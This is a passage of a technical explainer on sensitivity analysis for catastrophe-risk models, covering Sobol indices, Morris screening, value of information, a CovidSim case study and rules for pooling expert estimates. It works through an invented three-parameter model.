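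The invented model is a pure product, so its logarithm is a sum, log R = log a + log b + log c. Varying one parameter at a time therefore gives exact ratios. Moving b across its range multiplies R by 25 whatever the values of a and c, and multiplying the ratios for all three parameters gives the full 1,250-fold span of R. This shortcut fails for a model that adds up several routes to disaster, each of them a product, because such a model is additive on neither the original nor the logarithmic scale.

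Analysts who don't know whether their model is additive can check by running it once more with every parameter at its high value. In the invented model, the separate increases are 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.006, so adding them to the baseline would give 0.014, but the actual result is 0.05. A mismatch proves that the parameters interact, but a match doesn't rule out interactions, because those in opposite directions can cancel.

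Running the model again with every parameter at its low value may settle the decision. If raising a parameter never lowers the output, whatever the values of the others, every combination within the ranges gives a result between this one and the result with every parameter at its high value. If the highest possible R had been 0.002, the programme would not have been worth its cost on any expert's estimates, and the analyst could have stopped there. The actual results, 0.00004 and 0.05, are on opposite sides of the threshold.

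If a bar crosses the threshold, the analyst has found a value that a qualified expert defends and that reverses the decision when every other parameter stays at its base value. Later work with more parameters cannot undo that finding, though it may show that the value is unlikely. If no bar crosses, the analyst has learned much less, because a combination of changes might still reverse the decision. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) similarly uses one-way analysis to identify critical variables and joint analysis of several variables to judge how robust a decision is.

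### Two-way tables

The simplest way to look at combinations is to vary two parameters together and tabulate the results. The natural pair in the invented model is b and c, which have the longest bars. With a at 0.3, R takes these values, with those above the threshold in bold:

| | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.02 | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0015 | 0.003 | **0.0075** |
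| b = 0.2 | 0.0006 | 0.003 | **0.006** | **0.015** |
| b = 0.5 | 0.0015 | **0.0075** | **0.015** | **0.0375** |

The break-even value is now a curve, b × c = 0.01, which passes through the two cells at exactly 0.003. The whole first column is below the threshold, so someone convinced that c is 0.01 should reject the programme whatever the value of b. The dispute over b doesn't affect their decision, even though b has one of the longest bars in the tornado chart.

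The value of a can also change the decision. Raising a to 0.4 increases every cell in the table by a third and moves the two break-even cells above the threshold, while lowering it to 0.2 reduces every cell by a third and moves those two below it. The other fourteen cells stay on the same side either way. So a affects the decision only for people whose values of b and c already put them near the curve.

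A table with more values of each parameter becomes hard to read, so analysts often replace the numbers with colours to make a heatmap. The number of pairs is a bigger problem. Three parameters make 3 pairs, but ten make 45, and a five-by-five grid of values for each of the 45 takes 1,125 runs. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) includes a more compact version that gives one number per pair, the effect of changing both inputs by 10%. This fits every pair into a single table, but it again changes every input by the same percentage and gives no break-even values.

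Two-way tables also leave every other parameter at its base value. In Fouchier's chain, removing the two largest reductions together raises the risk 10,000-fold, which is less than the 33,000-fold change needed to alter the imagined regulator's decision. At least three inputs therefore have to move to change the decision. For such models, analysts vary all the parameters at once and use variance-based indices to divide the spread of the output among them.

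## Varying all the assumptions together

The simplest way to vary every parameter at once is Monte Carlo sampling. The analyst gives each parameter a probability distribution over its defensible range, then repeatedly draws a random value for each one, runs the model and records the output. After thousands of runs, the outputs form a distribution, which gives the mean, the median and the chance of exceeding any threshold.

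A range has only two ends, so the analyst also has to decide how likely the values between them are. In the invented model, R = a × b × c, the range of a is narrow (0.2 to 0.4), and a uniform distribution, which makes every value equally likely, is reasonable. A uniform distribution suits b badly, because half the draws would be above 0.26 when the base value is 0.1. A log-uniform distribution makes equal ratios equally likely, so b falls between 0.02 and 0.1 as often as between 0.1 and 0.5. A log-uniform parameter with lower limit L and upper limit H has

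mean = (H − L) / ln(H/L)

This gives 0.149 for b and 0.0746 for c. If the three parameters are independent, the mean of R is the product of their means:

0.3 × 0.149 × 0.0746 = 0.0033

The base case put R at 0.0015, half the threshold of 0.003. The mean of R is above the threshold, so the protective programme is now worth its cost, although no expert has changed an estimate. The median is still about 0.0015, and about 70% of draws fall below the threshold. But the other 30% account for 78% of the mean, and the base case leaves them out.

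The shape of the distributions matters as much as the ranges. Using uniform distributions for b and c would triple the mean of R, to 0.010. An analyst should rerun the sample with another plausible shape before relying on the mean.

The number of draws matters too. The standard deviation of R is 0.0049, and the standard error of a sampled mean is this divided by the square root of the number of draws. With 100 draws the standard error is 0.0005, which is larger than the gap between the mean and the threshold, so the sample could easily lead to the wrong decision. With 10,000 draws the standard error is 0.00005.

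### First-order and total-order indices

Monte Carlo sampling by itself is an uncertainty analysis. To find out which inputs cause the spread, analysts usually divide up the variance, the average squared distance of the output from its mean. When the inputs are independent, the variance splits in exactly one way into a part for each input, a part for each pair, and so on:

V(Y) = ΣVᵢ + ΣVᵢⱼ + ... + V₁₂...ₖ

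The parts for pairs and larger groups measure interactions. Dividing each part by V(Y) gives the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. In practice analysts report two of them for each input. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ has a given value and everything else varies. The total-order index adds every interaction that involves the input:

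Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

In *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol’ indices?*, Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2021) explain both indices in plain English. The first-order index, Sᵢ, is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ. The total-order index, Tᵢ, is the fraction that would remain, on average, if someone learned everything except Xᵢ. Analysts can therefore use Sᵢ to choose which parameter to study first, and Tᵢ to identify which parameters they can safely fix at any value in their range.

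An input can have a first-order index of zero and still have a large effect. Suppose closing borders early prevents a million deaths in one version of an epidemic and causes a million in another, equally likely version. Its average effect is zero, so S is zero, but T is large. A low S therefore doesn't justify dropping a parameter from the analysis.

### The invented model by hand

For a product of independent inputs, the indices need no sampling. They depend only on each input's squared coefficient of variation, v, which is its variance divided by the square of its mean. *Conditional* on b, the average of R is b multiplied by the means of a and c, so it varies exactly as much, in relative terms, as b does. This gives

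Sᵢ = vᵢ / D

Tᵢ = vᵢ × (the product of 1 + vⱼ over all the other inputs) / D

where D is the product of 1 + vⱼ over all the inputs, minus 1. D is also the squared coefficient of variation of the output. In the invented model v is 0.037 for a and 0.744 for both b and c, so

D = 1.037 × 1.744 × 1.744 − 1 = 2.15

| Parameter | Mean | v | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, chance of a trigger | 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
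| b, chance of escalation | 0.149 | 0.744 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| c, share of humanity killed | 0.0746 | 0.744 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.71, so interactions account for the remaining 29% of the variance. Nearly all of that (26 points) comes from the interaction between b and c, because a high b does far more harm when c is also high. The total-order indices add up to 1.3 because they count each interaction once for every input involved.

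Learning the value of b alone would remove about a third of the variance on average, but learning both b and c would remove 95%. Learning a would remove 2%, and fixing it at 0.3 would lose at most 5% of the variance. The tornado chart also ranked a last, but it could not show that learning b and c together would reduce the variance by more than the sum of their separate reductions.

Inputs that multiply each other can have first-order effects as well as interactions. In *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, a tutorial by Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), the table of exact answers wrongly gives a first-order index of zero to two inputs whose product appears in a test function. The tutorial's sampled estimate, 0.018, is correct, as the formula above confirms.

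### The sampling recipe

Most models are too complicated for a formula, so analysts estimate the indices from model runs. A naive approach would fix Xᵢ at one value, average the output over many draws of the other inputs, and then repeat this for many values of Xᵢ. With a thousand draws at each stage this takes a million runs per input. The standard recipe reuses runs and needs far fewer:

1. Draw two separate random tables, P and Q, each with N rows and one column for each of the k inputs.
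2. For each input i, make a hybrid table Pᵢ by copying P and replacing its column i with column i of Q.
3. Run the model on every row of P, Q and the k hybrid tables.

This takes N(k + 2) runs. With N = 1,000, the invented model needs 5,000 runs and a model with ten parameters needs 12,000.

One row of the invented model shows how the recipe works. Suppose the row in P is a = 0.25, b = 0.1, c = 0.04, which gives R = 0.001, and the row in Q is a = 0.35, b = 0.3, c = 0.02, which gives R = 0.0021. The hybrid row for b is 0.25, 0.3, 0.04, and its R is 0.003. The hybrid row and the P row differ only in b, so the gap of 0.002 between their results is entirely due to b. The hybrid row and the Q row have only b in common, so the more alike their results tend to be, the more b determines by itself. Averaging over all N rows gives the estimates

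Tᵢ ≈ mean of [f(P) − f(Pᵢ)]² / (2V(Y))

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − mean of [f(Q) − f(Pᵢ)]² / (2V(Y))

These are Jansen's estimators. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022) compared eight formulas for the total-order index, including Jansen's, in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. Earlier comparisons had depended on the test function and sample size each researcher chose, so Puy and colleagues randomized those choices, along with the number of inputs and the shapes of the inputs' distributions. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for estimating the true index.

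Estimates from too few runs can be negative or greater than 1, although the true indices always lie between 0 and 1. Some analysts treat a negative value as 0 and a value above 1 as 1. Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, a guide from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, advise against this because nobody can predict from one bad estimate what value the index will settle at. They recommend increasing the sample size N step by step and plotting the indices until they stop changing. In their example, a heart model with 14 inputs, the indices settled at a sample size of about 700.

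If each run takes hours, the analyst can fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and compute the indices from that. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) does this for a model of material strength, using an emulator built from 1,000 runs. The accuracy of the indices depends on how closely the emulator matches the model. The analyst should test the emulator on runs not used to fit it, particularly at the combinations of extreme parameter values where catastrophe models give their highest outputs.

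### Morris screening

A model with hundreds of inputs may take too much computation even to emulate. The usual first step is screening, which only identifies the inputs that hardly matter so that the analyst can hold them constant. The best-known method, developed by Max Morris, changes one parameter at a time but from many starting points.

The analyst rescales the inputs to a common range, picks a random starting point and runs the model. They then move one parameter by a step Δ and run it again, leave that parameter where it is, move the next one, and continue until every parameter has moved once. Each move gives an elementary effect:

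EEᵢ = [f(X₁, ..., Xᵢ + Δ, ..., Xₖ) − f(X₁, ..., Xₖ)] / Δ

One such path takes k + 1 runs, so r paths take r(k + 1). With ten paths, a model with ten parameters needs 110 runs instead of 12,000, and one with 900 parameters needs about 9,000 instead of 902,000.

For each parameter, the analyst then computes the mean absolute size of its elementary effects, which measures its overall importance, and their standard deviation, which measures how much its effect depends on the starting point. In the invented model with a at 0.3, raising b by 0.1 adds 0.0003 to R if c is 0.01 but 0.0075 if c is 0.25. Such a wide spread suggests that b interacts with another parameter, but a curved response to b alone would also produce a spread, and the analyst can't distinguish the two with this method.

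Saltelli and colleagues class Morris's method as global because it samples the whole input space. Its main weakness is that the result can change considerably with the step size, which the analyst chooses. It also doesn't measure each input's share of the output variance. An analyst with a large model can use Morris's method to cut hundreds of inputs to perhaps twenty and then compute Sobol indices for those.

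### The value of learning one parameter

Variance measures how uncertain R is, but that uncertainty matters to the person deciding about the protective programme only if it could change the decision. The expected value of partial perfect information is the expected gain from learning a parameter's true value before deciding.

To calculate it, the analyst has to state what a wrong decision costs. Suppose the invented programme would remove the whole risk, and that its cost is equivalent to losing a share 0.003 of humanity. Its net benefit is then R − 0.003. (If it removed half the risk at half the cost, every figure below would halve and the ranking would stay the same.) The value of learning b is

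E[max(0, E[R | b] − 0.003)] − max(0, E[R] − 0.003)

The second term is the net benefit of the best decision today. Since the mean of R is 0.0033, that decision is to fund the programme, for an expected net benefit of 0.0003. Once b is known, the mean of R is 0.0224 × b, so the programme has a positive net benefit only if b is above 0.134. There is a 59% chance that b is lower, in which case cancelling the programme saves 0.0017 on average. Learning b is therefore worth 0.59 × 0.0017, or about 0.001, which equals about 8 million lives in a world of eight billion people.

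By symmetry, learning c is worth the same as learning b. Learning a is worth 0.00014, or about 1 million lives, even though no value of a in its range could reverse the decision in the tornado chart. The chart held b and c at their central values, which put the break-even value of a at 0.6. With b and c at their means, the break-even value falls to 0.27, which is inside the range.

The variance shares and the values of learning rank the parameters in the same order but disagree about the distances between them. The first-order index of b is 20 times that of a, while learning b is worth only 7 times as much as learning a. The two measures separate further when the threshold moves:

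| Threshold | Value of learning a | Value of learning b or c alone | Value of learning b and c together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.00014 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| 0.012 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |

The variance shares are the same in every row. At a threshold of 0.012, b still explains 35% of the variance, but learning b alone has no value because the programme would not be justified whatever b turned out to be, as long as c is unknown. The value of learning b and c together also differs from the sum of their separate values. At 0.003 it is smaller, because learning either one often settles the decision. At 0.012 it is larger, because neither has any value alone.

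Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, found the same pattern in engineering. In their example, a structure fails if its load exceeds its resistance, and the owner can pay to strengthen it. One input, the error in the resistance formula, accounts for 7% of the variance of the logarithmic safety margin. If strengthening is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is above 1%, a threshold close to the actual 0.74%, that input accounts for 10% of the summed value of learning each of the four inputs on its own. If the threshold is 0.1%, its share falls to 0.5%, because learning it would almost never change the decision.

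Straub and colleagues also show how variance shares relate to the value of information. If the decision is to choose a single estimate of Y, and the penalty is the squared error, an input's first-order index is exactly the value of learning that input divided by the value of learning all the inputs. Variance shares therefore measure the value of information for someone whose only task is to estimate the output accurately. They suit a scientist who wants a better estimate of R more than an official who has to fund or reject a programme.

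The calculation needs few or no extra model runs. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, extend a method that starts from an ordinary Monte Carlo sample. For the invented model, the analyst would fit a smooth curve of R against b to estimate E[R | b]. For each draw, the analyst would take the fitted value minus 0.003, or zero if that is negative, then average the results and subtract the net benefit of deciding now. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, judged this kind of regression the most efficient approach. It also works when the inputs are correlated, provided the sample includes the correlation.

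Jackson and colleagues explain that the value of learning a parameter exactly is an upper limit on the value of any study of it. For a disputed parameter, that limit may be far above what research can achieve. An official choosing between studies of b and c, which have equal values here, should ask which dispute a feasible study could narrow. Waiting for the answer is also risky if the catastrophe could happen in the meantime.

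### Heavy tails

Variance squares each output's distance from the mean, so a few extreme draws can dominate it. The effect is moderate in the invented model, where a variance estimated from 1,000 draws has a typical error of about 12%. The error is far larger when disagreements about the parameters are wider. If the output is lognormal, with 90% of its probability within a factor of 100 of the median, estimating its mean to within about 10% takes roughly 250,000 draws, while estimating its variance equally well takes about four thousand trillion. A sample of ordinary size would contain none of the draws that make up most of the variance, and the indices would change with every rerun.

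Enforcing physical limits helps, because no model should let a probability exceed 1 or a death toll exceed the world population. Another remedy is to analyse the logarithm of the output. For log R in the invented model, the shares are 49% each for b and c and 2% for a, with no interactions. These shares describe disagreement about the order of magnitude of R rather than R itself, so a step from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 counts as much as a step from 100 million to a billion.

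Some researchers object to using variance even when it is stable, because two distributions can have the same variance and very different shapes. In a standard test case, y = x₁/x₂, the input distributions are chosen so that both inputs have a total-order index of 0.5462, although x₁ produces the longer tail. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli call this a "monster example" built to discredit the method. The numbers are contrived, but catastrophe models do have skewed outputs, so the objection is stronger for them than in most fields.

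Distribution-based measures compare whole distributions instead. The δ index is half the area between the output's probability density curve with all inputs varying and its curve with one input fixed, averaged over the values of the fixed input. It runs from 0 (no effect) to 1. A related index, PAWN, uses the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions, which are easier to estimate than densities from a limited number of runs. According to Venton and Wright, researchers who work on Sobol indices showed that the choice of settings could bias PAWN's results, and PAWN's developers replied that an informed user would be unlikely to choose the settings in question.

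Venton and Wright conclude that variance-based and distribution-based measures assess different kinds of influence, and that the input with the most influence on the variance may not have the most influence on the distribution. Neither measure replaces the value of information when a decision depends on a threshold, because neither includes the threshold.

### Inputs that depend on each other

The calculations so far assume that the parameters are independent, but in disputes among experts they often are not. For example, if experts differ only in how they define escalation, a high b goes with a low c. In the extreme case, b × c always equals 0.005, so R is 0.005 × a. The mean of R then falls back to 0.0015, below the threshold, and a explains all the variance. Sampling b and c independently would make them look like the decisive disputes and lead us to recommend the programme, even though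 the experts barely disagree about R.

Dependence can also be positive. If pessimists about b are equally pessimistic about c, so that c is always half of b, the mean of R rises to 0.0058. The first-order indices of b and c are then 0.95 each, which adds up to far more than the whole variance. Their total-order indices are zero because each parameter determines the other. As *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains, analysts can still compute Sobol indices for dependent inputs but can't read them as percentages of variance.

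One repair comes from cooperative game theory. An input's Shapley effect is the extra share of the variance it explains when the inputs are learned one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, stress that these effects are never negative and always add up to 1, even when the inputs depend on each other. In the case where c is half of b, the effects are 48% each for b and c and 4% for a. This division is fair in the game-theoretic sense, but it doesn't predict how much of the variance learning b would remove, which in this case is 95%.

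More recently, *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) proposes distribution-based counterparts of the first-order and total-order indices that allow for correlation. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit decomposition for dependent inputs, but requires the joint probability density to stay above some positive minimum throughout the inputs' ranges. This condition fails when experts regard certain combinations of input values as impossible.

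It is often better to remove the dependence before sampling. If b and c vary together because experts use different definitions, the analyst can settle on one definition and ask the experts again, or ask them to estimate the product b × c as a single parameter. If a shared cause such as the size of arsenals drives both, the analyst can add that cause to the model as an input. If neither is possible, the analyst can preserve the dependence by drawing each expert's values as a complete set, although the indices then also depend on the weight given to each expert.

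### CovidSim

In March 2020 a simulation from Imperial College London, later released as CovidSim, helped persuade the British government to suppress COVID-19 instead of letting herd immunity build up. The model follows individuals through households, schools, universities and workplaces. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) counted 940 input parameters in the model and carried out a global sensitivity analysis of it.

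Many of the 940 parameters, such as the vaccination settings, had no role in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers selected 60 that seemed worth testing and gave each a uniform distribution with limits based on data or expert knowledge. They then screened these with an adaptive method instead of Morris's. It starts with every input at a single value and fits a fast approximation to the model's results. It then tries more values of each input and refines those for which the model differs most from the approximation. Inputs that make little difference stay at one value and use few runs. Three exploratory rounds left 19 parameters.

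"Nineteen out of 940" therefore makes the model seem slightly simpler than the analysis showed. The sampling tested only 60 parameters. The other 880 were excluded by judgement, so the analysis would not reveal if any of them mattered.

For the final analysis, Edeling and colleagues ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. Both scenarios combined school and university closures, case isolation, household quarantine and social distancing. They differed in how infectious the virus was and in the number of new intensive-care cases per week at which some of the measures started and stopped. In the stricter scenario, these measures started at 60 cases a week and stopped at 15, while in the looser one they started at 400 and stopped at 300.

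Three inputs explained about half the variance in cumulative deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one: the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before infected people isolated, and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious). The latent period mattered most only briefly, at the start of the epidemic, so the ranking of inputs depended on the date as well as on the model. First-order effects accounted for a little under 80% of the variance in the stricter scenario and about 90% in the looser one, so interactions accounted for less than in the invented model.

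The researchers also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty. They divided the coefficient of variation of the output (its standard deviation over its mean) by the average coefficient of variation of the inputs:

| Scenario | Average input variation | Output variation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 0.195 | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| Looser | 0.195 | 0.39 | 2.0 |

CovidSim amplifies the uncertainty in its inputs threefold. By the same measure, the invented model amplifies uncertainty 2.3 times with only three inputs, and a model that multiplied 19 independent inputs as uncertain as CovidSim's would amplify it about fivefold. The threefold figure is therefore better evidence against relying on a single run than against CovidSim in particular.

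The original report predicted 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario, and the updated code gave 9,500 with the same settings. As in the invented model, the sampled runs had a much higher mean, almost double the result at the default settings, and their tail reached five or six times the original prediction. Part of the increase may come from the ranges, because some were not centred on the defaults. The delay before case isolation, for example, had a default of 1 day and a range of 0.5 to 3.5 days, so the average draw was twice the default.

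Even this wider distribution failed to capture the deaths the UK recorded. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Edeling and colleagues fixed the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at the outset, at 2.4 in the stricter scenario and 2.6 in the looser one. They also note that CovidSim did not explicitly include the spread of infection in hospitals and care homes, which accounted for a significant part of the British epidemic. The analysis therefore could not attribute any of the variance to the reproduction number or to spread in hospitals and care homes, however much they affected the number of deaths.

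## Combining experts: equal weights, full weight and the averaging rule

Sampling a model over a single set of distributions assumes that the experts agree on those distributions. When they don't, the analyst has to choose how much weight to give each expert and how to average their answers. Either choice can reverse a recommendation, so the sensitivity analysis should include both.

Suppose four experts each give values for a, b and c in the invented model R = a × b × c. As before, the protective programme is worth its cost if R exceeds 0.003.

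| Expert | a | b | c | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| Jones | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Khan | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| Lund | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.012 |

### Testing the weights

The analyst can test the weights in four steps:

1. Run the model once per expert with full weight, as if that expert were right and the others wrong.
2. Average the results with equal weights.
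3. Sweep one expert's weight from 0 to 1, dividing the remainder equally among the others, and note where the decision changes. Repeat this for each expert.
4. Leave out each expert in turn and average the others.

The R column above gives the full-weight results, and only Lund's values justify the programme. If all four results had been on the same side of the threshold, the analyst could have stopped there, because an average of the results always lies between the lowest and the highest. Full weighting also keeps each expert's values together. This suits a dispute between schools of thought, such as the one over how much soot a nuclear war would produce, because both schools may reject a value halfway between them.

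With equal weights the mean of R is 0.0037, so the average favours the programme although three of the four experts' own values do not. The last two steps show why:

| Expert | R without this expert | Weight at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ito | 0.0048 | 40% |
| Jones | 0.0046 | 44% |
| Khan | 0.0044 | 49% |
| Lund | 0.0009 | 19% |

Leaving out Lund cuts R to a quarter and reverses the decision, while leaving out any other expert raises R. The programme is worth its cost if Lund's weight is above 19%, not far below the 25% under equal weighting. People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on whether Lund has more than a 19% chance of being right.

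The sweep includes the other three tests. A weight of 0 leaves the expert out, 0.25 is equal weighting and 1 is full weighting, so a graph of R against each expert's weight shows the results of all four tests.

### Two meanings of "equal weight"

An instruction to weight the experts equally is incomplete until it also names a pooling rule. For estimates p₁ to pₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the two usual rules are

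arithmetic: w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + wₙpₙ

geometric: p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × ... × pₙ^wₙ

If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean is 1%. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, expected deaths are 50.5 million using the arithmetic mean and 10 million using the geometric mean.

In the invented panel, the equally weighted geometric mean of R is 0.0015, so the programme is no longer worth its cost. Lund's weight would have to reach 50% to change that decision. Leaving out any one expert does not change it.

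The plain geometric mean can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For estimates of 10% and 90%, it gives a 30% chance that the event happens and 30% that it doesn't. Analysts therefore often take the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and convert the result back to a probability. The difference is slight when the probabilities are small. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, the result is 1.04% instead of 1%.

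With the arithmetic mean, the result also depends on which quantity the analyst averages. In the influenza dispute, Fouchier's figures give less than one escape in 33 billion years, while his critics' infection rate without any of his reductions gives about one in 800 years. Averaging the two annual rates gives one escape in about 1,600 years, while averaging the two waiting times gives one in 16.5 billion years. The geometric mean gives one in about 5 million years for either quantity. A regulator who permits anything rarer than once in a million years would forbid the work under the first calculation and permit it under the other two. For expected deaths per year, the rate is the right quantity to average, because expected deaths are proportional to the rate.

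In arithmetic pooling, each expert's estimate sets a minimum for the average. If one of n equally weighted experts gives a probability of h, the average cannot fall below h/n, because no estimate can be below zero. One expert in ten who says 10% therefore keeps the average at or above 1%, even if the other nine consider the event impossible. In the invented panel of four, Lund's estimate of 0.012 keeps the average at or above 0.003, which is the threshold. The average would still favour the programme if the other three cut their estimates almost to zero.

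Under geometric pooling, very low estimates can dominate the result. A single estimate of zero makes the result zero. If nine experts say 10% and the tenth says one in a billion, the geometric mean is 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean is 9%.

### Pooling inputs or pooling results

The analyst can average the experts' inputs and run the model once, or run the model for each expert and average the results. Suppose a model multiplies two probabilities. One expert puts both at 0.1 and another puts both at 0.9. Taking the arithmetic mean of the inputs gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while taking the arithmetic mean of the results gives (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41.

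The gap of 0.16 is the covariance of the two inputs across the experts. It is positive because the expert with the higher value for one input also has the higher value for the other. If one expert had said 0.1 and 0.9 and the other 0.9 and 0.1, both would have calculated 0.09, but pooling their inputs would still give 0.25. Pooled inputs can therefore produce an answer outside the range of the experts' own answers. An analyst who pools inputs can't stop early just because every full-weight run supports the same decision.

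The invented panel's average inputs are 0.3, 0.13 and 0.0625, which give R = 0.0024. That is below the threshold, but the average of the experts' own results, 0.0037, is above it. Both calculations use the same experts and weights, and both take arithmetic means.

Whether to pool the experts' results or their inputs depends on why they disagree. Pooling the results assumes that one expert is right about everything, while pooling the inputs assumes that Lund may be right about b and Ito about c, and that being right about one parameter is no evidence of being right about the other. If Lund's high values all follow from one theory of how conflicts escalate, the analyst should pool the results, which in a Monte Carlo sample means picking one expert at random for each run and drawing all the values from that expert's distributions. If the values rest on unrelated evidence, the analyst can pick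 an expert separately for each parameter.

When a model only multiplies its inputs, pooling the experts' inputs with a plain geometric mean gives the same answer as pooling their results, which is 0.09 in the example. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.25 if the inputs are pooled and 0.17 if the results are pooled.

### The case for each rule

The arithmetic mean follows from probability theory if the experts represent rival hypotheses, one of which is right. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.55. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, uses the example of someone who knows nothing about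 a subject, hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and can't tell which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3.2%.

The strongest argument for the geometric mean is that experts' estimates may often be noisy readings of one quantity, each too high or too low by some factor, rather than rival hypotheses. A reading ten times too high and one ten times too low cancel in a geometric mean, but the high reading dominates an arithmetic mean. If the errors are lognormal and 90% of readings fall within a factor of 10 of the truth, the arithmetic mean of many readings is 2.7 times too high. The geometric mean of a few readings still leaves the true value uncertain, and expected deaths depend on the arithmetic mean of the possible true values. With four such experts, independent errors and no other information, the analyst should therefore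 multiply the geometric mean by about 1.3.

Geometric pooling also responds to very low estimates, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts in its favour. If the expert who said 0.1% changes to one in a billion while the other still says 10%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5% but the geometric mean falls from 1% to 0.001%. This fall is sensible if the expert has learned of a safeguard that makes the accident almost physically impossible, but dangerous if the expert is overconfident, as experts often are, because the other expert still stands by 10%.

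Evidence from forecasting favours the geometric rule, but only for ordinary questions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* concludes that geometric pooling typically beats arithmetic pooling on real data, citing work by Ville Satopää and colleagues. They tested it on 69 geopolitical questions, which is too few to tell whether events rated at 0.1% happen 0.1% or 1% of the time. Averaging odds geometrically also tends to give more extreme probabilities than arithmetic averaging, so it has an advantage wherever forecasters have been too cautious.

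*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that arithmetic pooling is the most widely used rule and often outperforms more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit. It also pairs arithmetic pooling with a squared penalty for wrong forecasts, and geometric pooling of odds with a logarithmic one. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it probabilities of 0.01% and 1% receive almost the same squared penalty (0.9998 and 0.98), but the first receives twice the logarithmic penalty (9.2 against 4.6). The harm from wrongly rejecting the protective programme depends on expected deaths, which neither penalty takes into account.

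Sometimes both averages are wrong. If two experts start from the same prior probability and then see independent evidence, their evidence should reinforce each other's conclusions. Tammet and his co-authors show that the correct combined odds are then

o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

where o₁ and o₂ are the experts' odds and π is the prior. Suppose two experts begin at 0.1% and independent evidence raises each of them to 1%. The combined probability is about 9%, although every average of 1% and 1% is 1%. Leaving out the correction for the prior would give 0.01%. Experts in a long-running dispute have usually read the same papers, so this formula would often count the same evidence twice, but an analyst should ask whether their evidence overlaps before averaging.

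The arithmetic mean of results is the better default for most disputed parameters, because the experts usually disagree about a mechanism and the decision usually depends on expected deaths. The geometric mean suits scattered estimates that come from a common method. When it is unclear which case applies, the analyst can try both rules and, if the recommendation changes, treat the choice of rule as another disputed assumption.

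### Pooling whole distributions

When experts give ranges instead of single numbers, averaging their percentiles is not the same as averaging their probability distributions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that averaging percentiles amounts to taking the harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities. The harmonic mean favours small values even more than the geometric mean does. For 0.01 and 0.99, the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the geometric mean about 0.1 and the harmonic mean about 0.02. The pooled distribution therefore gives little weight to values that only one expert considers plausible, so it is too narrow.

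Colson and Cooke compared the methods on 33 expert panels that had answered questions with known answers. At the 5% level, a statistical test rejected the accuracy of averaged percentiles in 18 panels and that of the equally weighted average of the distributions in only one. Pooling distributions can also improve the central estimate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of an equally weighted pool was a 29% better prediction than the average of the experts' medians.

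### Variance within and between experts

Once experts have their own distributions, the spread of the output has two sources. Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, separate them as follows:

V(R) = Σ wₘVₘ(R) + Σ wₘ(Eₘ[R] − E[R])²

Here wₘ is the weight on expert m, Eₘ and Vₘ are the mean and variance of R under that expert's distributions, and E[R] is the pooled mean. The total variance is the weighted average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. Dividing the variance of the means by the total gives the first-order index of an extra input that specifies which expert is right.

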